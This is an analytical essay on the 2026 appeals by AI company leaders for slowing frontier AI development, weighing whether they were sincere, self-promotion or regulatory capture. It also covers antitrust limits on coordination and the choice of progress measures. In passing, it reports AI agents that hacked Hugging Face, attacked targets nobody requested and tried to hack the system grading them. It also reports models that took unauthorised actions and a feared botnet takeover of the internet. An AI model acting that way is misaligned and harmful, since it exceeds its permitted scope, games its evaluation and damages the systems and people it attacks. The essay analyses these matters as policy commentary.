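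A government deciding whether to slow down most needs to know whether claims about the race with China are accurate. Speeches and lobbying records are poor evidence of that. Better evidence would be how many advanced chips China has, who is using them and how large its training runs are. American officials could learn more about all three if each country let the other inspect its data centres.

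## The 2026 appeals for a slowdown and how to read them

Outside inspection was also the first step in the plan for slowing AI that Amodei published in September 2026. The plan was one of several appeals for a slowdown that year, and the leaders who made them kept building AI.

### From June to December

Anthropic made the first appeal on 5 June, when it published a paper calling on frontier AI companies to slow down together because recursive self-improvement could outpace society's ability to manage the risks. The company did not offer to pause alone. The Next Web reports that it had filed confidentially on 1 June to sell shares to the public. It released Fable 5 on 9 June, three days before the government made it withdraw the model.

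The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, and more people signed later. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the employees wanted the option of a slowdown in case the technology outran the people building it, but were not yet asking for one. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

On 12 September, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. Musk replied within hours, "Dario is right," according to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). Hassabis also backed this direction. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman supported safety tests, independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping.

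On 29 September, the heads of the main AI companies had lunch with Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The one-page accord sets out four layers of checks, including outside evaluation and independent board-level oversight. The companies also promised to work to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it was voluntary. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

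The next round of appeals came on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. In his second essay, Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. VandeHei and Allen explain that the speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

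Altman and Brockman proposed that companies prove their safeguards before each step beyond human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). In the same statement, they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (OpenAI).

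On 4 December, Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures of progress, though he thought pretraining loss, the measure Pachocki had suggested, was not enough by itself.

### What changed Amodei's mind

Amodei thought the six-month pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023 made little sense. In his September essay, he explains that he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show such behaviour, so researchers can learn from them how it arises and how to prevent it. He believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

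He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. The agents' behaviour worried him more than the damage, which was small. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That puts the danger between March and September 2027, which is unusually specific for such a warning.

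His argument about 2023 is convincing for laboratory research, but governments could have used the extra time to write laws, train inspectors and negotiate with one another, none of which requires a powerful model to study. In the 11 weeks after his essay, the main result in Washington was a one-page voluntary accord. If governments had started in 2023, they might already have had some of the tools that the employees requested in July 2026. But they had much less evidence of danger then and might have wasted the time.

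### Sincere leaders caught in a race

Martin, at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the companies making the appeals are in a prisoner's dilemma. Even if their leaders sincerely want to slow down, he says, the stock market pushes them not to. AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei's September essay, when Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares at valuations of more than $1 trillion.

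RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), defends Anthropic's position with rough numbers. If the chance of a good outcome were 80% with Anthropic building the technology quickly, but only 60% with another company building it, then stopping alone would lower that chance. Anthropic could therefore refuse to stop alone and still consistently ask for a rule that slows everyone.

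The example favors Anthropic by assuming that it will win if it stays in the race. If its chance of winning is instead one in three, staying in raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. Any risk that Anthropic adds by speeding up the race must be subtracted from that gain.

Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry closely, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic could give up its lead and keep some of its influence. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still set a good example from second place, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate, so he sees little gain in other companies copying them.

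Leaders who are now trapped in the race may have helped to create it. Tegmark argued that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. This criticism is less fair to Amodei than to some other leaders, because in 2025 he publicly opposed an attempt to stop states from regulating AI when no federal law would have replaced their rules.

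### Rules that shut out rivals

Sacks has made the bluntest accusation of regulatory capture. He wrote that Amodei's rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small companies that adapt models for particular businesses. If audits and evaluators cost a company $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its annual revenue of around $65 billion on them. A startup with revenue of $20 million would have to close.

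A law could avoid this by covering only frontier models, but lawmakers would have to define them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California's AI safety law uses that number to define a frontier model. A federal law with the same threshold could miss some of the best models, while a lower threshold would reach smaller companies. Sacks's objection is therefore stronger than it would be if only the largest companies could afford to train a leading model.

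*Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, makes the same charge against American AI leaders as a group. It quotes Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, as saying that they want to turn a short technical lead into lasting barriers and go from "racers to rule-setters". The newspaper has its own interest in making the charge, because Amodei also supports chip export controls and stronger measures against distillation, both of which would hurt Chinese companies. But these are also the parts of his plan that best fit the capture reading, because they would hold back particular rivals rather than apply to everyone, as an audit would.

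Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions first. He notes that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He also doubts that outside evaluators would stay independent, because he expects that people who sit in Anthropic's offices and do the same work as its employees for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have the government and the threat of large fines behind them. Karpf and Sacks both think the proposals would favour Anthropic, but Karpf wants the government to regulate the industry more aggressively, and Sacks wants it to hold back.

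Amodei's November proposals address some of this. He now wants the law to require evaluators, which would give them the government's backing but would not settle who pays them. He also takes two positions that a company seeking protection would normally avoid. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that states should be free to go beyond a federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from being sued for harm.

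Amodei's position on lawsuits is better evidence than his position on state laws. Dozens of different state laws would burden a startup more than Anthropic, so a company like Anthropic could support them for selfish reasons. But a rich company has the most to lose in court, so a legal shield would be very valuable to it. Still, Amodei risks little by supporting liability until Congress is close to passing a bill.

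### Advertising the product's power

A company that warns its product may be too powerful to control is also telling investors that the product is very powerful. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes "responsible AI company" as a market position and points out that Anthropic warned the technology might be getting too dangerous to build after it had raised money and filed to go public. According to The Executive Brief, the technology journalist Tae Kim called the June appeal "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). Zhang writes in *Global Times* that a slowdown would let Anthropic present disappointing sales growth as responsible leadership.

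The timing of Amodei's essays is weak evidence that he wrote them to promote Anthropic's share sale. His September essay appeared the day after the press reported the company's plan to raise $100 billion, but Anthropic was preparing the sale from June to November, so almost any warning in those months would have fallen near some step in it. His November essay appeared 11 days after trading began, too late to attract buyers to the sale.

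Principled behaviour can be good for business. Atlas Daily, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company refused the Pentagon's demands. A company that saw this might expect a warning to win customers too.

The companies' admissions are harder to explain as advertising. Anthropic published a report on users who had tried to get Claude's help with research that could lead to biological weapons, and it disclosed that its own models had taken unauthorised actions. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. Advertisers rarely want the public to think there should be less of their product. The hacks may have worried people more than the appeals did, but the appeals are very unlikely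 to have reassured them.

A claim that brings a company publicity can also be true. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The announcement brought Anthropic attention, but the problem was real. Although experts said the attack needed an impractical amount of computing power, cryptographers were alarmed enough to set up an emergency review group.

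### Words against acts

An essay takes little effort to write, so actions are a better guide to motives. An action is useful evidence of sincerity if a sincere company would be much more likely to take it than a selfish one. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or selfish. If a sincere company would publish a warning 90% of the time and a selfish one 80% of the time, a warning should raise the observer's estimate of sincerity only from 50% to 53%. If a sincere company would delay its next model 40% of the time and a selfish one 10% of the time, a delay should raise the estimate from 50% to 80%.

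Even a selfish company has reasons to be careful, because an accident could bring lawsuits, new restrictions or the loss of its best researchers. The table compares what the companies did with what a company that cared only about profit would probably have done.

| Act | What a selfish company would have done | Does the act separate the readings? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training after incidents in the summer | Much the same, to avoid another accident | Hardly |
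| Anthropic let in outside evaluators | Let them in if it could choose them and expected rivals to have to follow | A little; they could expose false advertising |
| Anthropic postponed releases | Released any model that was safe enough to sell | Somewhat, but it could still use the models itself |
| Anthropic moved over 100 technical staff to safety and related work | Moved fewer | Yes, in favour of sincerity |
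| Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks | Started when its computers and staff were ready | Yes, if the delay was real |
| Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before new models help improve later ones | Possibly the same, because it costs little | Hardly |
| Both companies released stronger models | The same | No; leaders caught in a race would do it too |
| Anthropic signed huge computing contracts | The same | No, for the same reason |
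| Anthropic sold shares | The same | A little, against sincerity |
| OpenAI postponed its share sale | Postponed it if the market looked bad | A little, in favour of sincerity |

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026. The company also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). *Global Times* overlooks this when it cites the Wall Street Journal as noting that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its own work. Anthropic's steps must have cost money, but they followed incidents in which its models had acted without permission, and a company that cared only about its reputation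 might have done the same.

The six-week delay is more revealing because Amodei says no incident prompted it. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the staff who changed jobs came from the teams that push the frontier forward. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would postpone training further if necessary.

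Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up almost half its lead. The direct cost in lost sales is probably smaller. If the next model would raise Anthropic's revenue by a fifth, getting it six weeks later would cost about $1.5 billion, less than 2% of the $81.3 billion the company had just raised from its share sale.

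Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and needed the time and computers for later stages of their training. Kaplan's charts give this suspicion some support. 机器之心 found three unreleased Anthropic models on the charts, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Anthropic therefore had a much stronger model to work on during the delay.

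The charts do not show whether Anthropic had already planned a gap between training runs. A third commenter, Jacob Young, argued that a fake pause would be so outrageous that an insider would report it. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could settle the question more reliably by publishing the original training schedule and how the company used its computers during the delay. Until they do, the transfer of more than 100 specialists is better evidence of a real pause than the delay is, because the people involved know whether the transfer happened and a planned gap alone would not explain it.

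Even a real delay might have a selfish motive. In the week before Amodei's September essay, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, echoed the warning. A company whose researchers feel this way may have to slow down a little to keep them. The delay would then show that some people at Anthropic were sincere, but not necessarily that its chief executive was.

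The 14-day wait is a weaker signal because it is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require, and because he presents it as an experiment. It would be a stronger signal if Anthropic lengthened it to 60 days before any law passed.

**The share sales** count slightly against sincerity. Karpf wrote in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". On 19 November, Anthropic completed the largest share sale in history, and at one point that day investors valued it at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic now has public shareholders who will notice any slowdown. But a leader who believed that Anthropic had to stay near the front to influence its rivals would also have wanted the money. The prospectus's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity"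 proves little, because companies that leave serious risks out of a prospectus invite lawsuits.

Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale, saying it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu reports that the company was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so it gave up much less than it seemed to. The delay also let OpenAI avoid selling shares soon after AI stocks had fallen and OpenAI's agents had hacked other companies. On the day of the White House accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before those hacks. If that is right, OpenAI's leaders passed up a chance to act on a warning before they appealed for limits.

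Brockman's political donations are also hard to reconcile with a long-standing wish for strict rules. In 2025, he and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with Trump, who has promised not to "stifle" AI. However, they gave it before the events that OpenAI's leaders say changed their thinking, and they may have had other reasons for giving.

Despite their size, the computing contracts are the weakest evidence for choosing between the readings. *Global Times* lists a $35 billion deal with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, as well as the monthly payments to SpaceX. Anthropic would not buy so much if it expected everyone to stop, but Amodei has asked only for slower progress, and the company also needs computers to serve its existing customers and do safety research.

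The evidence therefore fits sincere but limited concern better than pure advertising, at least at Anthropic. Regulatory capture is harder to rule out, because a leader who thinks his company is the safest will sincerely want rules that it can meet and its rivals can't.

### What one company can do alone

The leaders' best excuse for continuing is that no company can slow down alone. Whether it is true depends on the step.

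| Step | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Admit evaluators, improve security, move staff to safety | One company |
| Delay a model by weeks or a few months | One company, if it accepts losing some or all of its lead |
| Wait 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | One company can begin; a law would have to bind the others |
| Set common limits on capability | The main rivals, and possibly lawmakers |
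| Let the government block training or a release | Congress, for a clear and lasting power |
| Limit Chinese companies as well | The American and Chinese governments |

A company can make its own next model safer without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic paused some training for several weeks in the summer and still completed a record share sale in November. But OpenAI also paused some of its work that summer, so neither company found out what happens when it pauses and its main rival does not.

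A longer delay could lose a company its lead. If Anthropic is three months ahead and waits a year, it will probably end up nine months behind. It could still choose to wait, but it would lose customers, researchers and influence. When leaders say that they can't slow down alone, they usually mean that they are unwilling to accept these losses, or that they think accepting them would do no good.

Amodei calls some forms of coordination between companies "legally challenging". In the United States, the main obstacle is probably competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts treat an agreement between rivals to produce less as one of the clearest violations. A safety motive may not be a defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because it believed low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.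 The court rejected the argument that competition itself was too unsafe to allow. Courts could rule the same way on a private agreement to train weaker models.

American law lets rivals ask the government for rules together, so the appeals themselves are lawful. It also generally allows companies to adopt a common safety test, as long as they don't use it to keep competitors out. The companies could therefore share evaluation methods and incident reports now. They would take a much greater legal risk if they agreed on how long each would wait before training its next model, unless Congress exempted them or a regulator set the limit.

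Pachocki's proposal partly avoids this problem. As Kaplan describes it, each company could adopt the same limits on its own and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. But a company can also drop such a limit on its own, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

Common limits also need a measure that companies can't easily evade. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out Kaplan's three objections to relying on pretraining loss:

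1. It can stop the wrong model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a lower capability score too, at 137 against 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
2. It is easy to game. A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model any weaker, at almost no cost.
3. It would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning exercises and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

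Lorica also relays the concern that companies could spend a pause in pretraining finding better ways to train, and might then quickly make up the lost time. Kaplan would also track what finished models can do, including how well they evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. These measures reflect the danger more directly, but rivals could more easily dispute the results, so they would need evaluators they all trusted.

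Kaplan's objections could be self-serving, since Anthropic may prefer a measure on which it does well. But he published Anthropic's figures alongside his objections, and anyone can check the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 against OpenAI's figures.

A conditional offer to pause would be better evidence of a company's motives than another short delay. The company would state in advance exactly how long it would pause if named rivals did the same, and let outside evaluators confirm that it had kept its word. A sincere company would risk little, because it would have to stop only if the others did, while a company that mainly wanted to win would fear that its rivals might accept. Anthropic's safety policy already comes close, since the company promises to match its rivals' precautions if all of them can show that they have contained the risk. A more specific offer might need government approval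 first, because American regulators have brought cases against companies merely for inviting a rival to fix prices.
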